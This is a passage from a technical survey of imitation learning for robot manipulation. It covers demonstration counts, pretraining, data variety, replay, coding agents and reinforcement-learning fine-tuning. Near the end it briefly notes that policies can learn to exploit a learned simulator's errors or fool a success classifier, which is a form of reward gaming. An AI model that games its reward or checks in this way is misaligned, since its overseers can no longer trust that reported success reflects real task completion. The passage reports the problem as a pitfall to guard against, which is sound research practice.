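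Apart from the constant, this is their result:

$$\text{extra cost}\ \lesssim\ \frac{S\,T^2}{n}$$

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better on the worst problems, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does. The T² scaling is compatible with Foster and colleagues' horizon-free guarantee because Rajaraman and colleagues let the expert follow a different rule at every step, so a longer task has more rules to learn.

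Suppose 100 situations are possible at each of 50 steps, and a run fails whenever it meets one that the demonstrations don't cover. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10% then requires 0.37 × 100 × 50/0.1 = 18,500 demonstrations, and guaranteeing 5% requires 37,000. If the easy demonstrations already cover 90 of the 100 situations at each step, and the correct actions in them haven't changed, the new demonstrations only need to cover the other 10, and 1,850 are enough to guarantee the 10% rate.

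Real robots need far fewer demonstrations because they can generalize between similar situations, whereas this learner treats a gripper 1.0 cm from the cube and one 1.1 cm from it as unrelated. But the proportions are a useful guide. The guarantee requires twice as many demonstrations when twice as many situations are missing, and twice as many again to halve the failures.

Random recording can easily miss a rare situation, so it helps to set one up on purpose. If a cube gets wedged against the edge of the table in only one run in a hundred, deliberately placing it there gives an example every time.

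### Reusing what the network has learned

Thomas Zhang, Katie Kang and colleagues studied the opposite case in *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022). In their setup, the learner has already learned a representation from several earlier tasks. This representation is a short list of numbers that summarises everything the policy needs to know about a situation, so on the new task the learner only has to learn how to turn it into actions.

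The linear case is the simplest. Suppose 50 numbers describe the state of a robot and its surroundings, and 7 numbers describe an action. A linear policy multiplies the state by a table of 7 × 50 = 350 weights, all of which must be learned. Now suppose a 5-number summary of the state is enough for every task in the family. The policy first computes the summary, using 5 × 50 = 250 weights shared by all the tasks, and then computes the action from the summary, using 7 × 5 = 35 weights specific to one task. If the shared weights are already known, learning a new task means learning 35 weights instead of 350.

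The shared weights are never known perfectly, so the bound has two terms:

$$\text{gap to the expert}\ \lesssim\ \frac{k\,d_x}{m\,N}\ +\ \frac{k\,d_a}{n}$$

Here k is the size of the summary, d_x and d_a are the numbers of state and action dimensions, m is the number of earlier tasks, N is the amount of data from each of them, and n is the amount of data from the new task. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. With ten earlier tasks and 1,000 units of data from each, the example gives 250/10,000 + 35/n. For n = 1,000, this is 0.025 + 0.035 = 0.06. Learning from scratch gives 350/n, so reaching 0.06 takes about 5,800 units of data from the new task, about six times as much.

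More demonstrations of the new task shrink only the second term. If the summary is poor, the 0.025 stays no matter how many the expert adds, unless training also changes the summary.

The bound assumes that the summary keeps the information the new task requires, which is doubtful for variant C. Training on tables with a single cube doesn't require the network to track a second one, so its summary may drop the number that the policy needs to detect a blocked path. Pretraining on many different tasks makes this omission less likely.

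### Kitchen tasks with and without pretraining

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test of these ideas. It contains 365 simulated household tasks. In 65 of them, the robot performs a single skill, such as turning a knob or closing a door. The other 300 are composite tasks, which chain several skills together. People steered the simulated robot through 100 demonstrations each for 300 of the 365 tasks.

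The test uses 50 tasks: 18 with a single skill, 16 composite tasks that are in the training data and 16 that aren't. The best of four models, GR00T N1.5 from NVIDIA, succeeded in 43.0% of attempts at the single-skill tasks, 9.6% at the composite tasks in the training data and 4.4% at the other composite tasks. Only the 4.4% measures zero-shot transfer. The 9.6% is in some ways more discouraging, because the model had trained on 100 demonstrations of each of those tasks.

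Nasiriany and colleagues then moved to ten new kitchens and collected 500 demonstrations for each of the 50 tasks. They trained GR00T N1.5 on 50, 150 or all 500 of these, with and without first training it on the 300-task data (to which they had added a large set of computer-generated demonstrations). These are the success rates:

| Demonstrations per task in the new kitchens | Pretrained on the 300 tasks? | Single skill | Composite, in pretraining | Composite, not in pretraining |
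|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 41.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 50 | No | 38.7% | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| 50 | Yes | 56.9% | 25.4% | 22.7% |
| 150 | No | 50.6% | 22.7% | 27.5% |
| 150 | Yes | 59.1% | 34.6% | 30.8% |
| 500 | No | 60.6% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| 500 | Yes | 68.5% | 40.6% | 42.1% |

The rows without pretraining probably aren't a start from nothing, since the public version of GR00T N1.5 has already learned from other robot data.

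The pretrained model completed only 0.2% of the unfamiliar composite tasks zero-shot, but with 50 demonstrations it completed 22.7%, twice the rate of a model without the kitchen pretraining. Nasiriany and colleagues estimate that pretraining replaces about two thirds of the new demonstrations, averaged over all 50 tasks. It replaces a smaller share on the unfamiliar composite tasks, where the model without kitchen pretraining would need about 110 demonstrations to reach 22.7%, based on interpolation between the rows.

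The number of new demonstrations needed depends a good deal on the pretraining data. When Nasiriany and colleagues pretrained only on human demonstrations, without the computer-generated ones, 50 new demonstrations gave 32.3% on the unfamiliar composite tasks, almost as much as 500 without pretraining. When the human demonstrations covered only 50 tasks instead of 300, the figure was 23.8%. The number of pretraining tasks mattered much less for the single-skill tasks (52.0% against 57.0%), perhaps because both datasets already covered those tasks.

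None of these policies is reliable enough for household use. In the pretrained rows, success on the unfamiliar composite tasks rises by about 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in demonstrations. If this trend continued, reaching 90% would take roughly 150,000 demonstrations per task. That extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to be a forecast, but it suggests that collecting more demonstrations of the same kind is a poor way to get from 42% to 90%.

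### The Toyota study

Robot experiments often have so few trials that chance could explain the result, and the experimenter usually knows which policy is expected to do better. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) took unusual care to avoid both problems.

The team pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations from more than 500 of its own tasks and from public datasets. It then fine-tuned this policy on single tasks and compared each fine-tuned policy with one trained on the same task from scratch. On the real robots, each policy attempted each task 50 times under each set of conditions. The trials ran in random order, and the person running them didn't know which policy was in control. An overlay on the camera image helped that person put the objects back in the same places.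 Other people rechecked about 27% of the runs and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those.

The clearest saving came from setting a breakfast table, a long task that wasn't in the pretraining data. After fine-tuning on 15% of the demonstrations, the pretrained policy got significantly further through the task than a policy trained from scratch on all of them. The from-scratch policy was a weak baseline, though, because it never finished the task. In simulation, averaged over five long new tasks, fine-tuning needed less than 30% of the data to match training from scratch, a figure the team got by interpolation.

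How much pretraining helps depends on how success is measured. The pretrained policy reached a significantly larger share of milestones on four of the five long real tasks. Its whole-task success rate was significantly higher on two, and the results on the other three were inconclusive. On the simulated long tasks, the difference in whole-task success was significant only with at least half of the task's demonstrations. Pretraining helps a policy get partway through a task with very little new data, but finishing the task reliably takes more data.

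One exception was a simulated task, turning a cup upside down, where the fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of runs and did worse than the policy trained from scratch. In 89 of 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. This problem disappeared under altered conditions, but the fine-tuned policy did worse at stacking plates. After the evaluation, the team discovered that it had scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly, which may have hurt the pretrained policy.

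The statistics account for chance differences between runs of one trained network, but not for differences between networks trained from different random seeds, which were large in Codevilla and colleagues' driving experiments. So the average advantage of pretraining is well supported here, but the results for single tasks could change if the network were trained again.

### Variety or quantity

An engineer with time for 1,000 demonstrations can record all of them in one scene or record ten in each of 100 scenes. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, using more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 runs on real robots. They taught robots single tasks, such as pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad, and always tested them in new places or with new objects.

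They scored each run between 0 and 1. In the mouse task, the distance from a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number N of different scenes in the training data, each with its own mouse:

$$1-\text{score}\ \approx\ 1.26\,N^{-0.68}$$

Each doubling of the number of scenes therefore removes about 38% of the remaining shortfall. But when the set of scenes was fixed, scores rose with the number of demonstrations only until they levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per scene.

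With 50 demonstrations in each of 32 scenes, or 1,600 in total, policies for four tasks succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts in new places with new objects. For two of these tasks, four people collected all the data in one afternoon. But the last few percent take far more data. According to the formula, a score of 0.99 in the mouse task takes about 1,190 scenes, or almost 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per scene. Lin and colleagues fitted the curve to only six points, the largest with 32 scenes, and haven't tested this prediction.

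They deliberately left out transfer to new tasks, so their curves don't show how many scenes it takes to get from one cube to ten. But the curves level off because the fifty-first demonstration in the same kitchen mostly shows situations that the first fifty already cover, and that should also hold for harder tasks. For variant C, variety would mean obstacles of different shapes in different places along the path. A thousand demonstrations with the same cube in the same spot would be consistent with the rule "always swerve left after 10 cm".

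### One demonstration per task

Dreczkowski and colleagues needed so few demonstrations because they removed most of what the policy had to learn. Their method, MT3, doesn't train a policy on the demonstrations. It stores them and uses them like this:

1. The robot receives a short description of the task and a depth image of the object.
2. A program looks for stored demonstrations of the same kind of action and picks the one whose object best matches in shape and position.
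3. It estimates how the object has moved and turned compared with the demonstration, and moves the gripper to the corresponding starting point.
4. The robot replays the recorded motion from there, without looking again.

In a comparison on 20 tasks, MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than behaviour cloning with 50. In the main experiment, people recorded one demonstration for each of 1,000 tasks in 17 hours. The robot then succeeded in 78% of attempts at these tasks. On another 100 tasks, with objects it had never handled and no new demonstrations, it succeeded in 68%.

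The saving depends on each task being a single interaction with one object, such as opening a box or wiping a window. Tasks that need millimetre precision, such as putting a plug in a socket, often failed because the robot can't correct its motion once the replay has started. Dreczkowski and colleagues also expect the robot to run into any obstacle on its path. The method could therefore deliver cubes one at a time with very few demonstrations, but it wouldn't solve variant C unless another program made the robot clear the way first.

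Behaviour cloning narrowed the gap as the data grew, but MT3 stayed ahead at every amount of data tested. An ordinary cloned policy did about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as with 600 spread over 12. MT3 benefited less from such variety because it always copies one demonstration and can't combine two. Its performance on familiar tasks even dropped, because with more objects to choose from, it sometimes picked a demonstration involving the wrong object. Storing and replaying demonstrations is still probably the better choice when the harder task is simple and only a few demonstrations of it are available. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect cloning to overtake MT3 with enough data, but their experiments didn't reach that point.

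### Generated demonstrations

If people can't record enough varied demonstrations, a computer can try to generate them. MimicGen, a widely used program from 2023, works much like RageVLA's data generator. It moves pieces of a human demonstration along with their objects and keeps the runs that succeed in a simulator. For each of 60 single-skill tasks, Nasiriany and colleagues used it to turn 100 demonstrations into 10,000.

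This data lowered success on unfamiliar composite tasks from 32.3% to 22.7% with 50 new demonstrations. Nasiriany and colleagues attribute the drop to the uneven quality of the generated runs. The runs also all show single skills, so adding them may have hurt by reducing the share of composite tasks in the training mix. With 500 new demonstrations per task, the drop shrank to two percentage points.

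Simulated data can still help a real robot. Nasiriany and colleagues trained GR00T N1.5 on 30 to 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks in a real kitchen. Adding data from the simulated kitchens raised average success from 61.8% to 79.8%, with 20 attempts per task. Success on the longest task, moving two items from the sink to the dish rack, rose only from 55% to 65%.

Rearranging pieces of a demonstration doesn't work when the new layout calls for a different motion. For these cases, *RoboRecast* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent that lists what each phase of the demonstration has to achieve, such as gripping the cup by its side and then setting it down inside a cabinet. The agent rebuilds the scene in a simulator and plans a motion that should have the same effects in the new layout. If the simulated cup hits the cabinet door, the agent looks for the cause, moves that part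 of the path outwards and tries again.

On four real tasks with changed layouts, policies trained with this data succeeded in 53.8% of attempts, compared with 33.8% for MimicGen's data and 40.0% for data from CP-Gen, a more flexible method related to MimicGen. The agent can find a new path around an obstacle, which the data generator behind RageVLA could not do. But it keeps the original demonstration's list of required contacts and results. If the only solution is to pick up and move the obstacle, a person still has to demonstrate that step because it isn't on the list.

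### Forgetting the easy task

Fine-tuning on harder tasks can make a model much worse at easier ones. Nasiriany and colleagues trained a model in four phases, starting with single-skill tasks and then moving to increasingly long composite tasks. Success on the single-skill tasks fell from 41.5% after the first phase to 13.9% after the second and 10.6% after the fourth. Success on tasks with two or three stages fell from 24.5% to 1.7% over the last two phases.

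The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old demonstrations into the new training data. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM*. They first trained π0.5 on 28 single-skill tasks from RoboCasa365, then on 415 demonstrations of four composite tasks, such as loading a dishwasher. For replay, they added 20 old demonstrations of each single-skill task, or 560 in all.

| Training | Single-skill success | Composite success |
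|---|---|---|
| Single-skill tasks only | 48.0% | 0% |
| Then composite tasks | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| Then composite tasks with replay | 49.8% | 10.3% |
| PRISM, also with replay | 56.4% | 20.0% |

Replay completely prevented the forgetting, but composite success fell by about two fifths. One likely reason is that more than half of the demonstrations in the mixture showed easy tasks. An engineer who uses replay to keep the old skills may therefore need more demonstrations of the hard task.

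PRISM avoids the trade-off by storing the skills separately. Each family of skills, such as picking and placing, gets its own small set of extra weights, which training on the composite tasks doesn't change. Every skill also gets a second set that can change. Before each chunk of actions, a small network called the router uses the camera images and the instruction to set how much each skill contributes.

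The higher single-skill score is partly due to extra help, because Tao and colleagues tell the system which skill each single-skill task requires. On the composite tasks, with 100 attempts at each of the four, the lead over plain fine-tuning is small enough to be chance, but the lead over replay isn't. On a real robot, PRISM succeeded in 55% of composite attempts, compared with 50% for replay and 45% for plain fine-tuning, but each method had only 20 attempts, so each 5-point gap is a single attempt.

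Tao and colleagues also measured how much the composite tasks reuse the single skills by comparing how the network's weights changed in composite training and in single-skill training. About 56% of the composite change (by the sum of squares) was a combination of the single-skill changes, compared with almost 0% for randomly rotated versions of them. They suspect that much of the rest relates to moving from one skill to the next, which no single-skill demonstration shows. This fits the combined LIBERO tasks, where robots finished the first half and then stalled. It also suggests that the most valuable demonstrations of a composite task are those that show the transitions.

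### Programs that need almost no demonstrations

All these numbers are for networks trained on demonstrations. In *Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the commercial AI model Claude Opus 5 instead receives images from the key moments of a few demonstrations, along with the recorded motion. It then writes an ordinary program that finds the objects with a depth camera and moves the arm, tests the program in a simulator and improves it. The final program runs without Claude.

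The test used 60 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, half with objects in new positions and half with new instructions. All the demonstrations came from the original tasks, so the test measured transfer directly. Kang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations the agent received and ran each finished program 50 times. The programs succeeded in 96.3% of runs with three demonstrations, 93.0% with one and 94.9% with none.

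The demonstrations made the agent's first attempts much better. Its first program succeeded at least once on 29 of the 60 tasks with three demonstrations, but on only one task without any. Most of this advantage was gone after a few rounds of testing, because the agent could measure the scene and work out a grasp by itself. The demonstrations also saved little time, since reading them took almost as long as the extra attempts. Testing was more important. In an earlier version of the experiment, programs for nine tasks succeeded in 440 of 450 runs when the agent could check its work, but in only 117 when it couldn't.

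On a few tasks, success depended entirely on whether the agent had demonstrations. One task was to open a cabinet's bottom drawer, whose handle is too low for an ordinary grip. Without demonstrations, the agent wrote 33 versions of its program, concluded that the handle was out of reach and scored 0 out of 50. The demonstrations showed a person opening the middle drawer by pressing down on the handle with a tilted gripper while pulling. Using this technique, the agent opened the bottom drawer in all 50 runs. But when the task was to put a plate on top of the cabinet, the agent with demonstrations gave up early and scored 0, while the one without them kept looking and scored 50.

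Demonstrations matter much more when the instruction leaves out what the result should look like. RoboDojo, another collection of simulated tasks, has instructions such as "build a tower" that don't specify which tower. On nine tasks, many of this kind, programs written with three demonstrations succeeded in 95 of 450 runs, and programs written without demonstrations never succeeded. On four of these tasks, the agent without demonstrations could handle the objects well but wasn't told what to build. Another six tasks, such as plugging in a charger, require very precise contact, and no program completed them, with or without demonstrations.

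*Auriga Technical Report* (StellarEdge AI technical team, 2026) describes a newer system that drops the practice runs as well. GPT-6 Astra controls the robot directly, with tools for measuring distances, previewing motions and checking each result. It gets no demonstrations and only one attempt at each scene. On RoboCasa365's 50 test tasks, it succeeded in 73.2% of 250 attempts overall and 57.5% of those on the composite tasks that Nasiriany and colleagues had kept out of pretraining. Their best cloned policy, with 500 demonstrations of every task, reached 52.5% overall and 44.0% on those composite tasks. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the simulation stands still while the model measures and previews. The figures also come from the company that built the system.

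These results show that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the kind of agent. A cloned policy needs examples of the situations it will meet, while an agent that can already predict how objects behave needs a demonstration mainly for what it can't work out or look up, such as an unstated goal or a trick for a low handle. Variant C would probably need none. The number still matters for tasks that require fast reactions, because a small cloned policy reacts many times a second. A large model can take seconds to respond, and a program that only measures at fixed points may miss a cube that slips.

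### The numbers side by side

The next table summarizes the main results. "New demonstrations" means demonstrations of the tested task, counted per task. Tasks and definitions of success differ between studies, so rows are directly comparable only within the same study, except for the two studies that use RoboCasa365's unfamiliar composite tasks.

| Task | Starting point | New demonstrations | Success | Study |
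|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar composite kitchen tasks | Pretrained on 300 tasks, human and generated data | 0 | 0.2% | Nasiriany and colleagues |
| Same | Same | 50 | 22.7% | Same |
| Same | Pretrained on 300 tasks, human data only | 50 | 32.3% | Same |
| Same | No kitchen pretraining | 500 | 33.3% | Same |
| Same | Pretrained on 300 tasks, human data only | 500 | 44.0% | Same |
| Same | GPT-6 Astra with measuring and checking tools | 0 | 57.5% | StellarEdge AI |
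| Four composite kitchen tasks | π0.5 trained on single skills | About 100 | 17.5% | Tao and colleagues |
| Setting a real breakfast table | No pretraining | Full set | 0% | Toyota team |
| Folding towels in new places | No robot pretraining | 1,600 in 32 scenes | 87.5% | Lin and colleagues |
| Real tasks with one interaction | Stored demonstrations, replayed | 1 | 78% | Dreczkowski and colleagues |
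| Same kinds of task, new objects | Same | 0 | 68% | Same |
| LIBERO tasks with new layouts or instructions | Coding agent, no demonstrations | 0 | 94.9% | Kang and colleagues |
| Same | Coding agent, three demonstrations of the original tasks | 0 | 96.3% | Same |
| Nine RoboDojo tasks, often with unstated goals | Coding agent | 0 | 0% | Same |
| Same | Same | 3 | 21% | Same |

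## A cloned policy as the starting point for reinforcement learning

If nobody can or will demonstrate the hard task, reinforcement learning can train a cloned policy on it, but only if some of the policy's attempts earn a reward.

Suppose a task has ten stages, such as the ten deliveries in variant A, and the only reward is 1 for completing all of them. A policy with a 10% chance of passing each stage completes the task on average once in 10¹⁰ attempts. At one minute per attempt, the first reward takes about 19,000 years. A cloned policy with an 80% chance of passing each stage succeeds in 10.7% of attempts (0.8¹⁰), so its first reward takes about nine minutes on average.

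Starting from a cloned policy helps much less if one stage requires something the policy hardly ever does. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time at each of nine stages but only 1 time in 10,000 at a tenth, such as clearing a blocked path, it completes the whole task about once in 75,000 attempts, or once every 52 days. That many attempts is feasible in a simulator but difficult on a real robot.

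In *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train vision-language-action models (VLAs), with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On the long tasks of Libero-10, a VLA cloned from one demonstration per task succeeded in 17.3% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 91.7%. On a set of two-armed tasks, a model that had seen no demonstrations of them never succeeded, either before or after reinforcement learning.

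Starting from a cloned policy sometimes speeds up reinforcement learning without improving the final result. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA to put objects on a plate in a simulator. Cloning 140 demonstrations beforehand halved the number of reinforcement learning steps needed, but the model reached about the same final level without this cloning. It had already learned from other robots' data, and it earned a small reward for grasping the right object, so it didn't have to complete the task by luck to start learning.

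### How training can destroy the start

Many reinforcement learning methods train both a policy network and a value network. The value network estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and training shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Behaviour cloning provides only the policy, so the value network starts with random estimates. If those estimates are 0.3 for pushing the cube away from the spot and 0.1 for pushing it towards the spot, the first updates shift the policy towards pushing the cube away.

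In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) paired a moderately good policy with an untrained value network, and the policy soon got worse. One remedy is to run the policy unchanged for a while and train only the value network on the results. Successful demonstrations alone aren't enough, because a value network needs examples of both good and bad outcomes.

Training can also erase skills before they lead to any reward. A network uses the same parameters for early and late stages, so an update that improves the first stage can make the last one worse. In the ten-stage example, suppose completing each stage now earns a reward of 1 point. An update raises the success rate of the first stage from 80% to 95% but lowers that of the last three from 80% to 40%. The average reward rises from 3.6 to 3.9 points, even though whole-task success falls from 10.7% to 1.6%.

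Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had to deal with this problem in *Video PreTraining* (2022). They cloned a Minecraft player from about 70,000 hours of online video, after another network, trained on a much smaller set of labelled recordings, had worked out which keys and mouse movements the players used. Further training then took the agent to different items:

| Training | Items reached |
|---|---|
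| Cloning | Logs, planks, crafting tables |
| Cloning, then fine-tuning on early-game play | Also wooden and stone tools |
| Cloning, fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Also iron tools and diamonds, and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost nothing |

The agent earned a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe. When Baker and colleagues left out a penalty for departing from the cloned policy, the agent got no further than crafting tables. They attributed this to the agent losing skills it would need later, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it was still learning to collect logs.

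### A penalty for leaving the cloned policy

The penalty that Baker and colleagues used works like this:

1. Make two copies of the cloned policy and freeze one of them.
2. Let the other copy attempt the task, and record its rewards.
3. In each situation it visits, compare its action probabilities with those of the frozen copy.
4. Update it to increase the reward minus a penalty for the difference, and return to step 2. The penalty usually gets weaker as training goes on.

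Averaged over the policy's attempts, training maximises

$$\text{reward}\ -\ \beta\sum_{t}\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

In variant C, this penalty discourages the behaviour the task requires. Suppose clearing the path takes ten steps, and the cloned policy gives the right action a probability of 0.001 at each of them. A policy that always clears the path incurs a penalty of β ln 1000, or about 6.9β, per step, for a total of about 69β. If finishing the task gives a reward of 1, the reward exceeds the penalty only if β is below about 0.0145. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 6.9, so a policy that keeps pushing one cube into the other scores better than one that solves the task. Training would move away from the solution even if the policy found it by chance.

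If β is small enough to allow the new behaviour, it does little to protect the old skills. Suppose a late stage offers two actions, and the policy's probability of choosing the right one falls from 80% to 40%. At β = 0.0145, the penalty is only about 0.006 per decision. Mattes and colleagues found a similar conflict in their stacking experiments, where a penalty for departing from the one-cube skill preserved that skill but left success with three cubes at 3%.

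Ashvin Nair and colleagues had used a more selective method in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2018). They trained a simulated arm to stack blocks, adding an imitation loss on the demonstrations to the usual training. They dropped this loss wherever the value network rated the policy's own action above the demonstrated one. They also started some episodes from demonstrated states. The method handled stacks of up to six blocks, including tasks that neither cloning nor reinforcement learning could solve alone. The demonstrations showed the stacking tasks themselves, so this wasn't transfer from small stacks to tall ones.

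An imitation loss on easy demonstrations may suit variant C better than a penalty on every action, because it preserves the pushing skill on an open table without directly penalizing a different action at a blocked path. The two behaviors can still interfere with each other, because one network has to learn both.

### A guide for the first part of each episode

Uchendu and colleagues avoid the problem of damaging the cloned policy by leaving it unchanged. In their method, Jump-Start RL, it acts as a guide for a second policy, the explorer:

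1. Measure how many steps the guide usually needs for the task, and call this number h.
2. In each episode, let the guide act for the first h steps and the explorer for the rest.
3. Train the explorer on the results.
4. Once the two together succeed often enough, reduce h and return to step 2, until the explorer does the whole task.

The explorer therefore starts close to the reward and learns the task from the end backwards. Uchendu and colleagues prove that this can save an enormous amount of practice. Without a guide, some simple methods of random exploration need an amount of experience that grows exponentially with the horizon T on the worst problems. With a suitable guide, and finitely many situations and actions, the shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of

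$$C\,A\,T^{5/2}\sqrt{\frac{S}{n}}$$

Here S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and n the amount of experience. By this bound, a task twice as long needs 32 times as much experience for the same shortfall. With exponential growth, doubling the length of the ten-stage example would instead raise the number of attempts from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰.

C is again a coverage ratio: the best policy visits any situation at most C times as often as the guide does. The guide has to reach the situations the best policy visits, but it can choose poor actions in them. In variant C, the guide never reaches a table with the path cleared, so no finite C exists and the guarantee doesn't apply. The guide may even make things worse by jamming both cubes against the edge of the table before the explorer takes over. Uchendu and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a guide that stands still can make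 learning slower than random exploration.

In a simulator where an arm had to grasp one particular object among several, cloning from 20 demonstrations succeeded in 5% of attempts, reinforcement learning that also trained on the demonstrations in 29%, and Jump-Start RL in 54%. With 20,000 demonstrations, cloning reached 48% and Jump-Start RL 55%, so Jump-Start RL improved on cloning most when demonstrations were scarce. Choosing h at random in each episode gave about the same final results as reducing it step by step, so good starting situations seem to matter more than their order. The order may still matter for some algorithms. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a change in starting situations can make methods that learn only from their latest attempts lose what they have learned.

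One experiment directly tests transfer from an easy task. The guide had learned only to pick up any object, while the explorer had to pick up a specific one. The explorer did better than reinforcement learning without a guide, but worse than it did with a guide trained on the harder task. Because the harder task still includes picking up an object, this experiment is closer to variant B than to variant C.

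### Episodes that start from demonstrated situations

A simulator can also put the robot straight into any situation from a demonstration. Bauza, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DemoStart*, use this to train an arm with a three-fingered hand. They don't clone the demonstrations at all, because the method uses the recorded situations and ignores the actions. The procedure is:

1. Take one ordinary starting situation and eight from a demonstration, spread from its beginning to its end.
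2. Let the policy try the ordinary start four times.
3. If it fails every time, move to the next start in the list, which is usually easier because less of the task remains. If it succeeds every time, draw a new list.
4. If it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, run 50 training episodes from that start. Then draw a new list.

The mixed results matter because the policy has no better attempt to learn from if every attempt ends the same way. A start with a 50% chance of success passes the four-attempt test 87.5% of the time, and one with a 1% chance passes about 4% of the time. As the policy improves, training moves towards earlier starts without anyone planning the order. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (Hermann, Argus and colleagues, 2019) had used a similar idea with ten demonstrations per task. Its program made the starts and the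 simulated physics harder when the success rate rose above 60%, and easier when it fell below 40%.

In one task, the hand had to insert a plug into a socket. DemoStart solved it 99.6% of the time in simulation, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward never solved it. Bauza and colleagues first recorded 12 demonstrations in which the plug always started upright. When they made the task harder by letting the plug start in any orientation, they added only eight demonstrations, which showed the plug being turned upright but not inserted. Reinforcement learning connected the two parts, so no demonstration had to show the whole of the harder task.

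For variant C, an engineer could do something similar by recording a few runs in which the expert only moves the second cube aside. This requires a simulator that can restore saved situations, and the resulting policy must then work on a real robot. Bauza and colleagues' success rate with the plug fell to 64% when they transferred the policy to the real hand.

### Which harder variants improved in VLAs

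Liu and colleagues compared two versions of OpenVLA after training on 16 objects and 16 table surfaces. One had cloned 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a number beyond which more demonstrations no longer helped. The other had practised with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then changed the task in various ways:

| Change | Cloning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
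| None | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Two new objects, one to pick | 29.7% | 57.8% |
| Object and plate outside the usual area | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Arm starts in a new pose | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

The gain was largest, at about 46 percentage points, when the arm started in a new pose or the object moved. The robot then has to correct its course, and the planner's demonstrations contained no corrections. During practice, the policy missed objects and learned to try again. Practice brought no extra robustness to a new table surface, where both versions kept about 90% of their usual success rate. DAgger might have achieved some of the same gains, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it. Their study also covers only one kind of task, in simulation.

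None of these changes requires a new rule, since the robot still has to pick up the named object and put it on the plate. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested changes that do require different actions in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. They trained a cloned π0.5 further with PPO on the original LIBERO scenes and instructions, which raised its success during training from about 80% to 88%. On LIBERO-PRO, its average success was about 34% with swapped objects and 18% on new tasks, both before and after reinforcement learning.

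As with the CoinRun agents, "repeat the familiar motion" and "go to the named object" earn the same reward in the training scenes. Chen and colleagues added mirrored or shifted scenes in which the same instruction required a different motion, and trained on each original demonstration together with its altered version. This raised success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%, and most of the gain remained after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning results come from one training run per model, and none of that training used the swapped scenes, where the two rules would have earned different rewards.

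Results on longer tasks vary. In *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026), reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning by 7 to 15 percentage points on three of LIBERO's task sets, but by only 1.6 points on the long tasks. That gain is much smaller than in *SimpleVLA-RL*, where the model had seen one demonstration per task and had far more room to improve. The starting policy can also determine whether reinforcement learning helps at all. In *In-Context VLA* (2026), reinforcement learning lowered one model's success rate on LIBERO from 90.4% to 87.8%. After better supervised training had raised the same model to 95.6%, reinforcement learning added 1.8 points.

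Physical Intelligence has applied the approach to real robots. Its model π\*0.6 (2025) learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by people. A value network estimates how close the robot is to success at each moment, and these estimates are used to label each action in the training data as better or worse than expected. In use, the policy is given the "better" label so that it produces actions of that kind. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. But the robots had practised these same tasks, so the results show that practice makes a policy faster and more reliable, and provide little evidence about transfer.

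### The price of practice

In Liu and colleagues' simulator, reinforcement learning overtook cloning on new objects and tables after about 400,000 steps. At ten commands a second, those steps would take one real robot about 11 hours of continuous movement, not counting the time to put objects back.

Hermann and colleagues point out that random exploration can also endanger a real robot and its surroundings. Starting from a cloned policy makes the early attempts less random, but the policy still has to try actions that no expert has shown to be safe. Practising in a simulator avoids this danger, and *VLA-RFT* (2025) uses a learned simulator instead of a hand-built one. However, the policy can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

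Reinforcement learning also requires someone to define success. In *REBOOT*, Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023) trained a four-fingered robot hand to turn objects into a given position. People supplied 400 images of the desired result for each task, and a network learned to recognise success from them. A policy can learn to reach positions that such a network wrongly classifies as successes, so Hu and colleagues kept retraining the network with images from the policy's own attempts as examples of failure.

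A robot hand learned only the easier part of its task by behaviour cloning. People demonstrated how to pick up a dropped object, and the cloned policy picked it up between attempts at the harder part, turning the object within the hand, so that the hand could practise without supervision. Turning the object was too difficult to demonstrate by remote control, so the robot learned it by reinforcement learning. Reusing data from earlier objects and tasks cut the training time by about half.

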